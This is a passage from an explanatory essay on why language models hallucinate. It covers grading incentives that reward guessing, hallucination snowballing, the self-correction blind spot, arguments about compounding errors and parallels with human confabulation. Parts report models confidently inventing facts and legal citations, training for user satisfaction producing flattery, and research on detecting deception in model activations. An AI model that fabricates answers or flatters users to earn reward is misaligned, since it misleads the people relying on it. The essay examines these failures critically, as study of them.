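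The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers instructed the models always to answer, so the check worked differently. Instead of abstaining, each model picked the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points. That gain came from the second attempt, so it doesn't show that models can abstain without lowering their score.

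Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Ordinary users also seldom say how serious a mistake would be, so a model would still have to judge the stakes for itself.

### Shameless guesses and imitated experts

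In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the exam comparison to hallucination in general. At school he would fill in bubble C when he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question. But he never wrote "John Smith" under a history question, although the name had perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. He thinks shame keeps most people from making such unlikely guesses. Models have no shame, he argues, and training rewards even their wildest guesses when they turn out right. He thinks the behavior that needs explaining is that models sometimes decline to answer, which he attributes to post-training. He is arguing against the view that hallucination is an inhuman malfunction and therefore a sign of blind pattern-matching.

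The comparison suits graded tests better than pretraining. Alexander writes that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, but the pretraining loss, −log p̂(x), heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 (natural log), whichever date is right. A model that puts 99% on one date and divides the rest evenly has a loss of 10.5 if that date is wrong. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to spread its probability when it is uncertain. That uncertainty is lost when the software picks one date, because the sentence reads the same whether the date's probability was 1 in 365 or 99 in 100.

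Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, emphasize imitation instead. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), on their If Anyone Builds It website, uses the example of a legal brief. Lawyers cite real cases in their briefs and would never write that they don't know the case law. If a model trained to predict such text lacks a suitable precedent, an invented case is closer to what a lawyer would have written than an admission of ignorance. Instructing the model to say "I don't know" may not help, because it can follow the instruction by imitating a lawyer who would admit ignorance but happens to know the cases, and so still invent them.

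The procedure in the *Nature* supplement, which abstains only as often as other writers do, is a mathematical version of the same idea. The idea needs some qualification for current assistants, because they abstain more when a question states a large penalty for errors. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize that other kinds of training could in principle fix hallucinations, but they think that in practice training for user satisfaction has produced flattery instead. They also limit their claim to what training reinforces, and write that the resulting machinery inside the model is "anyone's guess".

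### Do models know that they are guessing?

Alexander goes further, writing that when researchers observe a model while it hallucinates, they see features related to deception, so the model in effect fails a lie-detector test. He doesn't name the researchers, but his source is probably *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*, makes the same claim and draws it from that paper.

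To build their detector, Hendrycks and his co-authors instructed a model to be honest in some prompts and dishonest in others, and looked for a direction in its internal activity that separated the two. That direction correctly classified more than 90% of new examples of the same kind. At each token, the detector adds up how far the activity points away from honesty across 20 of the model's middle layers. In a single sentence, they report having observed that it can identify deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements. They don't say there how many hallucinations they tested or what share it detected, and they leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research. In his earlier post, Alexander says that the honesty signal falls "whenever" a model hallucinates, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

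It is also unclear what the detector measures. In one test, the model played a student who had received a D- and truthfully told the teacher the grade. The detector still reacted slightly at the grade, where the model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. *Representation Engineering* interprets this as a potential for dishonesty. But if the detector reacts when two continuations are almost equally likely, it might react to a guessed birthday for that reason, even if the model is not being deceptive. It also reacted to phrases in which the model only discussed the consequences of lying.

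Later work gives more reason for caution. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing such a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, another 2025 study, Liars' Bench, found that detectors fail to generalize from one type of lie to another. Alexander dropped his original title, "Lies, Not Hallucinations", after friends objected. Calling an answer a lie implies that the model is hiding a better one, but a model that writes "John Smith" may not have a better answer.

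### What the impossibility proofs cover

Two proofs from 2024 have encouraged the belief that hallucination can never go away. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) consider an imaginary world in which every question has exactly one correct output. They list every model in a given class, at every stage of its training, and define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one question. A stronger version makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

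The argument is sound, and it shows that no computable model can solve every computable problem. It doesn't give an error rate for the questions people ask, because it chooses the correct answers specifically so that the models fail. It also counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which wouldn't normally be called one.

The other proof, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, is closer to ordinary practice. Kalai and colleagues credit it as the source of the estimate based on facts that appear once, but it did not cover abstention. The 2026 version does, though its bound still applies only to the extent that the model remains calibrated, as measured by δ. Post-training can break that calibration by moving probability from guessed dates to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They add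 that a small model's limits can be easier for it to recognize, since a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

### Guessing and the ability to infer

If a model invents a birthday because training and grading made guessing a better policy than admitting ignorance, we learn very little from the error about whether the model can draw a conclusion from premises, just as a student who bluffs through a history exam may still be good at geometry. Explaining invention this way doesn't establish that models can draw such conclusions, either. The mathematics behind the explanation applies to every kind of error, including miscounted letters, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to models processing text as tokens rather than letters.

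The mathematics also doesn't settle whether a model can tell that it is guessing. Researchers apply the cutoff rule in Theorem 1 to a model's probabilities from outside, and the proof doesn't require the model to check them itself. However, the SimpleQA results hint that GPT-5-mini may have been able to tell. When the question didn't mention scoring, it answered 36.8% of the time, and 43% of those answers were right. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered almost everything. This added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly declined the questions that it would have got wrong. It may have used some signal about its own memory, or it may have noticed that a question looked obscure, which anyone reading it could also have done.

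## How many errors come from answering without reflection?

Models make some mistakes because they never learned a fact, such as a person's birthday, but they also make mistakes about things they could have worked out. One explanation is that they answer too soon. Defenders of machine reasoning compare text that a model generates without checking to the first thing that comes into a person's head. A mathematician who blurts out a wrong answer can still do mathematics. Similarly, they argue, a model's unchecked errors show that it didn't reflect, but don't show how well it reasons when it does.

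Researchers can test whether haste keeps a model from showing what it can do. If it does, the model should make fewer errors when it works through a question before answering, and it should be able to spot many of its mistakes on a second look.

### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that language models could not do System 2 thinking. He illustrated the difference with driving and chess. An experienced driver can talk while driving, and a strong chess player can beat a novice without much thought. Against an equal, the same player has to consider the options, and plays much better with time to think than in a blitz game. LeCun is a critic of language models, but their defenders can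 accept his comparison and argue that the remedy is to give the model time to think.

LeCun's reason was that a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people spend longer on harder problems. But he also noted that the total computation grows with the number of tokens in the answer. A model that writes out its working therefore does more computation than one that replies in a word, and it can use the earlier steps when producing each new token.

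The comparison with human fast and slow thinking has limits. A model's "slow" thinking, its chain of thought, is its fast thinking run for longer, with the text it has written serving as memory. People can think silently, but a model in free-running generation has to produce a token at every step. "Reflection" can also mean either working something out before answering or checking the answer afterwards, so evidence that working something out first helps is not evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

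### Hallucination snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 said no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where an early mistake leads a model to make further false statements that it would otherwise avoid.

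Researchers tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third set listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another, and none did. To justify a wrong answer, a model has to make a false claim about a factor, a senator or a flight, so the researchers could check that claim separately.

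The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Zhang and colleagues think the models learned this order from English speakers, who often answer first and explain afterwards. Answering first meant that the models had to determine the answer in a single step, and the explanation then had to fit that answer even if it was wrong.

There is a theoretical reason to think that one step is too few. William Merrill, a member of the team, had shown with Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only a limited class of problems in one step. This class, TC⁰, contains problems that a circuit can solve by doing many operations in parallel, with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. Tracing a route seems to need operations in sequence, because we can't tell which flight could come third until we know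 where the second lands. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, finding routes and testing for primes are both outside TC⁰.

The theory applies only above some level of difficulty, though, and nobody has shown that 12 flights or a five-digit number exceeds it. It fits the senator questions less well, because they depend mainly on searching memory. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. For the primes, a likely reason is that only about one in nine numbers in that range is prime, so "No" is a sensible guess if you haven't done the division.

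The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claim in each of its wrong answers. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The prime number results are the weakest part of this evidence. ChatGPT rejected only 125 of its 339 false factorizations, and the right reply to every check was "No", the same word that had begun the wrong answer. A model that tended to say no to questions about numbers would have passed. That tendency can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the models first said yes and then rejected their own details.

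Sometimes a model repeated its error when the researchers asked about it separately. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a senator from North Carolina who had attended Dartmouth College, though he never did. When asked separately, it replied that he had graduated from there in 1917. Zhang and colleagues don't count such cases as snowballing, since the model made the same false claim even when it had no earlier mistake to justify.

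The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question to test whether reasoning before answering would reduce errors. Each cell below gives the error rate without the phrase, then with it.

| Questions | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% → 0.4% | 74.8% → 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% → 0% | 87.0% → 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% → 27.8% | 88.4% → 4.2% |

When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 out of 1,500 to 58, and ChatGPT's fell from 902 to 141. Most errors on these questions therefore came from answering first. But the researchers chose the questions because they expected them to take more than one step, so we can't apply the same proportion to errors in general.

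Snowballing still occurred within the written steps. In 55 of its 58 remaining errors, GPT-4 relied on a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then made up a third to match. The models also sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps, which counts as solving the problem but not as deriving the answer.

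These models are long out of date, but early commitment still matters. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined short answers from 18 models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 16% to 47% of the post-trained models' hallucinations, the right answer had a probability of at least 20% when the model committed to a wrong one. This proportion rose with model size. Reflection might rescue some of these answers, though a 20% probability doesn't identify the right candidate. In the other cases, the right answer had little or no probability. Thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it might lead the model to abstain.

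### The self-correction blind spot

A model can't start a new session in the middle of an answer, so its mistake stays in the text, and everything that follows depends on it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures how much this matters by putting the same error in two places. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." In one version, that sentence is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and let the model continue. The model politely corrects the user's 3 but ends its turn without correcting the 3 in its own reply. The study's 2026 revision adds tests on errors that models made themselves.

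Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A value of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own text. On school mathematics problems with planted errors, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recovered from 65.2% of the user's errors and 1.9% of its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

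The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. A lack of knowledge can't explain these failures, because the same model corrected the same error when it appeared in the user's text. Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's text. The table gives the models' average accuracy on each set of problems.

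| Problems | Error in user's text | Error in model's text | Error in model's text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| 448 harder problems, with errors from real model solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections. But "Wait" usually introduces an objection when it follows a statement, and every solution in the benchmark contained an error, so the hint was always justified. The results therefore don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, which any test of deliberate self-review has to measure.

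Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use in post-training. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so the examples seldom include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several collections of training text. The median example contained none in the collections for ordinary assistants, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Reasoning models also had small or negative blind spots.

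The internal activity of two small models also differed according to whose text contained the error. When Tsui shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for a user's error, its accuracy on the school problems where the error was in its own text rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work differently. It isn't clear whether the pattern represents who wrote the error or where the error appears, because the experiment can't separate the two. An error in a user's message comes just before a fresh reply, whereas an error in the model's own text often comes at a natural stopping point.

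### Rejecting a claim and repairing a solution

A model may easily correct an error that it would never have made. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on their own, and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Excluding the competition-level problems from one collection raised the results for that collection to between 10.5% and 12.5%, still far below the 87% of false claims that GPT-4 rejected.

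Much of this gap comes from differences between the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether 13 is a factor of 9677, they had already found the mistake, and the model only had to answer yes or no. Rejecting the claim takes one division, while showing that 9677 is prime by trial division takes 25, one for each prime up to its square root. They also asked the question in a new session, without the wrong answer that the claim had supported. Tsui gave models the whole faulty solution, and they had to find the error, correct it and finish the problem.

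A rough calculation shows how much harder this is. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of them wrong, and a model judges any single step correctly 87% of the time. If its judgments are independent, the chance that it flags the bad step and passes the other nine is

0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

and it still has to put the solution right. A model with a good eye for isolated claims can therefore be a poor reviewer of long arguments.

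The errors also differed. GPT-4 had mostly answered before doing any working, whereas the small models' mathematical errors come largely from solutions they had written out step by step, so working through the problem had not prevented them. Some of these errors must reflect real gaps in ability. Others may not, since a model could notice the mistake but still fail to solve the problem, and Tsui's scoring would count that as a failure. Tsui therefore calls the figures a lower bound.

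The share of errors caused by a lack of reflection therefore depends heavily on which errors we count. On questions chosen to make hasty answers go wrong, GPT-4 made about 95% fewer errors when it worked through the problem before answering. Small models that had already shown their working fixed about a tenth of their errors or less when they reviewed their answers. The share for everyday questions is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from these experiments.

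### Do errors compound?

Reflection takes more tokens, and LeCun has argued that more tokens mean more errors. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer falls to 50% after about 70 tokens and to 37% after 100. At 0.1%, it takes about 700 tokens to fall to 50%. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

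If the formula described real models, thinking step by step should have made GPT-4 worse at finding primes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the formula assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Fridman interview.

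The error rate is unlikely to be constant across tokens. Once a model has written "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" carries almost no risk, while a date or a "No" may decide the whole answer. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore assign a high error rate to a few key tokens and a rate close to zero to the rest. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carried a 1% risk and the others carried none, the answer would be correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 carried that risk, it would be correct 0.004% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues based their model on other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

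The assumption that errors are independent also fails, because earlier errors make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones, a chosen proportion of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made at turn 100, even though adding the right number to a wrong total counted as correct.

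Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and link it to snowballing. A model that has learned to continue the patterns in a text will tend to continue a pattern of mistakes. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they still got worse as errors accumulated, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a self-conditioning effect that grows stronger with scale. The accuracy of Qwen3 reasoning models, however, stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the effect by starting afresh on each turn rather than by noticing the errors.

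Extra tokens also helped within a single turn. When DeepSeek-V3 had to give the total directly, it couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers, while R1, its reasoning version, handled over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If its error rate was constant and its errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 additions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks can come from mistakes in carrying out a plan, so they don't prove that a model can't reason.

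The assumption that errors are permanent matters most for reflection. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance per step of going off track and r the chance of getting back. The probability of being on track after n steps is then

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If e is 1% and r is 10%, the probability of being on track levels off at 91%, however long the text becomes. These values are illustrative, and Miranda hasn't yet reported a fit to real data. Unlike LeCun's formula, this one allows mistakes along the way as long as the model ends up on track, which is usually what someone who wants an answer cares about.

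A commenter in a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, made the same point, that a model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer. Another participant replied that long outputs drift away from anything in the training data, and that models would struggle most where "thinking is not done in public", because the text there contains few examples of people correcting themselves. Tsui's count of correction words fits that prediction. In the two-state model, ordinary assistants have a low r because their training data contains so few recoveries. Adding "Wait" raises r without changing the network. Reasoning models recover far more often, even though they also write one token at a time.

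## Do people make the same kind of error?

Defenders of machine reasoning argue that some people confidently make things up and still reason, so confident fabrication alone can't show that a model doesn't reason. This parity argument removes one piece of evidence against models but doesn't show that they reason. Critics such as Marcus answer that people's errors have a different cause. A critic could also say that people reason only when they are not fabricating, so their good reasoning at other times is irrelevant. Both replies depend on what human fabrication is like.

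Psychologists use "confabulation" for a false account that someone gives sincerely, without knowing it is false. Some researchers prefer this term to "hallucination" for models too, partly because, as *Confabulation* (2024) explains, it doesn't imply that a model has sensory experiences. But the term does imply sincerity and a lack of awareness, and a model's wrong answer alone doesn't establish either.

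### Explaining a choice after the fact

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. The right half also receives what a person sees on the left side of their view, so after the operation the patient can't name a picture shown there. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, tested a boy they call P.S. He looked at a dot while words appeared to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds. When the key words of a question went to the right half of his brain, he could spell out an answer in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, but he couldn't say what the words had been.

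*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes Michael Gazzaniga's best-known experiment, in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to point to matching cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When the experimenter asked why he had chosen each card, he said it was simple, because the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In a similar test in *A little history goes a long way*, a patient's right hemisphere received the command "stand up". He stood and explained that he had needed to stretch.

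The patient's explanation of the shovel was a sensible guess from the information his speaking hemisphere had, but he had no sign that he was guessing. Still, this evidence comes from a few people with unusual brains, and LeDoux and his co-authors warn that the case of P.S. shows what can exist rather than what normally does.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in healthy people in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected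 something. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. There was no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's explanations were for swapped and unswapped choices. The effect is called choice blindness.

A preference between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, and they rarely have reason to suspect a card trick. The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but not that they usually invent their reasons for important decisions.

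In an earlier review, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. The pairs, from left to right, received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with general theories about what causes such behavior, much as an onlooker would.

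A milder reading of the stocking study is that position influenced shoppers by making the last pair they handled seem better made. A shopper who praised the knit would then be correctly reporting a step in the choice but missing its cause. *Reason and less* describes a similar case, in which an employer chooses the more attractive of two equally qualified candidates and cites that candidate's qualifications as the reason. The paper warns that such cases may differ from split-brain confabulation more than they resemble it. The employer did consider the qualifications, so the explanation is incomplete, whereas in the split-brain case the chicken shed had no part in the choice of the shovel.

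### Claiming to know what does not exist

People also claim knowledge they can't have. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Delroy Paulhus and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with 150 names and terms, 30 of which the researchers had made up. People claimed to know some of the invented items, but they claimed to know the real ones more often. The researchers could therefore separate what people knew from how readily they claimed to know things.

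In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied why people claim to know about things that don't exist. One of their lists had 15 financial terms, three of them invented, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. Warning people that some items were invented didn't eliminate this relationship. In another experiment, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz claimed to know more about nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard one. People seem to have judged whether they knew a place partly by how knowledgeable they felt about geography.

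Overclaiming only partly resembles what Grok did with "13 monkeys in a blender", because ticking a box to say a term is familiar takes much less invention than supplying a meaning and a Reddit post to support it.

### When the check on memory fails

Neurologists see more elaborate inventions in some patients with brain damage. *Confabulation*, a 1995 book chapter by Moscovitch, reproduces an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to his frontal lobes. HW had been married for more than 30 years but said he had been married for about four months. He said he had four children, laughed, and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" Asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted them. Later he said that this was his second marriage and that his first had ended in divorce. When the interviewer pointed out that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, HW agreed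 and said that the first marriage had been invalid.

Moscovitch calls HW's claim of a four-month marriage a primary confabulation and his claim that the children were adopted a secondary one, because he produced the second to reconcile the first with facts that contradicted it. GPT-4 similarly invented a factor to support its claim that a prime number wasn't prime. HW's secondary confabulations are false, but adoption is a reasonable explanation for how a man married for four months could have four grown children, and an invalid marriage would get around the Church's objection to divorce. HW was drawing inferences while confabulating, which is a problem for the critic who says that people reason only when they are not fabricating.

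HW was also partly aware of the problem. He joked about the four children before anyone challenged him and accepted that his story sounded "a little strange", but he went on believing it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, some monitoring had survived but had little control over his beliefs.

Moscovitch explains confabulation by distinguishing two ways of retrieving a memory. In associative retrieval, a cue brings the memory up automatically, as a song might bring back a particular summer. Strategic retrieval is a deliberate search that starts when the cue isn't enough. It includes checking whether the retrieved memory answers the question and fits with the person's other knowledge. If it doesn't, the search starts again. Moscovitch argues that confabulation happens when a faulty search or a misleading cue produces something false, and the person reports it without a proper check. In later work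 with Asaf Gilboa, he divided the check into a quick, automatic feeling that a memory is right and a slower, deliberate comparison with other knowledge.

On this theory, losing memories isn't enough to make someone confabulate, because a person with a working check would reject a false memory or say nothing. Moscovitch reports that even among patients who confabulate, the most common error is failing to answer. He also rejects the idea that they usually invent things to fill gaps or avoid embarrassment. Those motives might explain HW's adoptions, but not why he said four months in the first place. So the usual explanation for fabrication in models, that grading rewards a guess, has no clear counterpart in primary confabulation.

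Some of the best evidence on how much reasoning such patients keep comes from Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. As *Disorders of memory* recounts, Sergei Korsakoff wrote in 1889 that his patients could play chess, make witty remarks and "draw correct deductions from given premises". *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) reports average IQs of 102, 105 and 97 for three groups totaling 45 patients, close to the population average of 100. Their average scores on memory scales, which also have a population average of 100, were 77, 55 and 67.

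Those figures don't settle the question, because confabulation often fades in the first weeks or months and many patients took the tests long afterwards. Kopelman also describes a man, C, whom doctors tested during a stay of about 12 weeks in a London hospital in the early 2000s. C confabulated persistently during the stay. He thought the year was 1976, and he said his brother had emigrated, though his brother visited him every week. His IQ was 90, against an estimated 101 before his illness, so he kept much of his general ability. But he did very badly at listing words that begin with a given letter, and at a card-sorting task that requires people to work out a rule and drop it when it changes.

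C's results suggest that the failure may not be confined to memory, and *Over a Century of Study and Still Misunderstood* stresses that the syndrome varies more, and can involve more kinds of cognitive deficit, than its usual definition implies. Moscovitch's theory also suggests that the failure may extend beyond memory, since he describes strategic retrieval as "problem-solving routines applied to memory". If he is right, the faulty check is a kind of reasoning, and patients keep the ability to draw conclusions from whatever memory supplies. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* defends a rival theory, that the brain fails to filter out memories irrelevant to present reality. It cites studies in which patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on tests of planning and mental flexibility than equally forgetful patients who didn't confabulate. That would make the check more separate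 from general reasoning than it is in Moscovitch's account. On either theory, a person can lose a check on memory and still reason about other things, which is enough for the parity argument.

### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation in models

In 1987 Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked ones, which patients produce when someone questions or tests them, and spontaneous ones, which come without prompting. According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, he noted that provoked confabulations resemble the mistakes healthy people make when they try to remember something after a long delay. Spontaneous confabulation is the more clearly pathological form.

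*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this division to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. It replaces the clinician's judgment with three measurements: how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens (a narrow spread stands for confident delivery), how much it elaborates, and the gap between its reported and actual confidence. These measurements sort responses into six categories. On 50 responses, the categories matched the researchers' hand labels with an agreement (κ) of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

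The test used 200 responses to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, some with the model's reasoning switched on and some with it off. With reasoning off, the model refused to answer 69% of the time and was right 3% of the time. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and was right 17% of the time, but 66% of its responses were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose slightly, from about 10% to 17%, but it also gave many more wrong answers, which a table of accuracy alone would not show.

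The clinical labels fit these results less well than they first appear to. Every response followed a direct question, so every confabulation here was provoked in Kopelman's original sense, though "spontaneous" has since come to mean confident and elaborate. Switching reasoning on also gives the model more room to elaborate, so it could move answers into the spontaneous category partly by making them longer. The results also come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people use.

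Kim and colleagues take a different pair of terms from human psychology. They call a model's error a confabulation if no change that users or developers make while running the model produces the right answer, for example because the model lacks the information. They call it a semantic illusion if the model has the relevant information but still gets the answer wrong. The standard human example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah's ark. They are competent readers, but they miss the false detail because it is close enough to the right one.

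The Moses question weakens the argument from Hofstadter's bridge question, since people who understand a question can also miss what is wrong with it. But people are much harder to fool when the wrong name fits poorly, as Nixon's does. The question about transporting the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt looks more like the Nixon version, so GPT-3's answer may still have been a worse error than the one people commonly make.

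### What healthy people have to go on

Most people who can't remember a capital city know that they can't, and often know whether they would recognize it. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart tested this by asking people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognize the answer, then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions whose answers they had felt they would recognize. This "feeling of knowing" is fallible, as overclaiming shows, but it gives people a reason to keep searching or to say "I don't know".

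People also often remember where they learned something, which helps them judge it. Source amnesia means remembering a fact but not where it came from. Healthy people have mild forms of it, as when someone repeats a rumor and can't say who told them. Moscovitch, quoting his own earlier work, describes confabulation as source amnesia "magnified and extended to include a lifetime of experience".

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for an injured passenger suing the airline Avianca, filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, argues that a human legal assistant wouldn't have done this, because an assistant would understand the difference between a case and a string of names and numbers that looks like one. A citation must refer to a real judgment, and its wording doesn't show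 whether it does. A human assistant can usually remember looking up a case they cite, but the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used had no access to legal databases in which to look one up.

An assistant who invented a case would also risk being fired. The court fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, but ChatGPT faced no penalty. Nagel cites research showing that people generally make more accurate decisions when they know in advance that they will have to justify them. This supports part of Alexander's explanation, that shame keeps people from writing "John Smith" on a history exam. Developers could in principle build a similar penalty into training, so the lack of a social penalty is better evidence of how developers have trained models than of whether models could reason.

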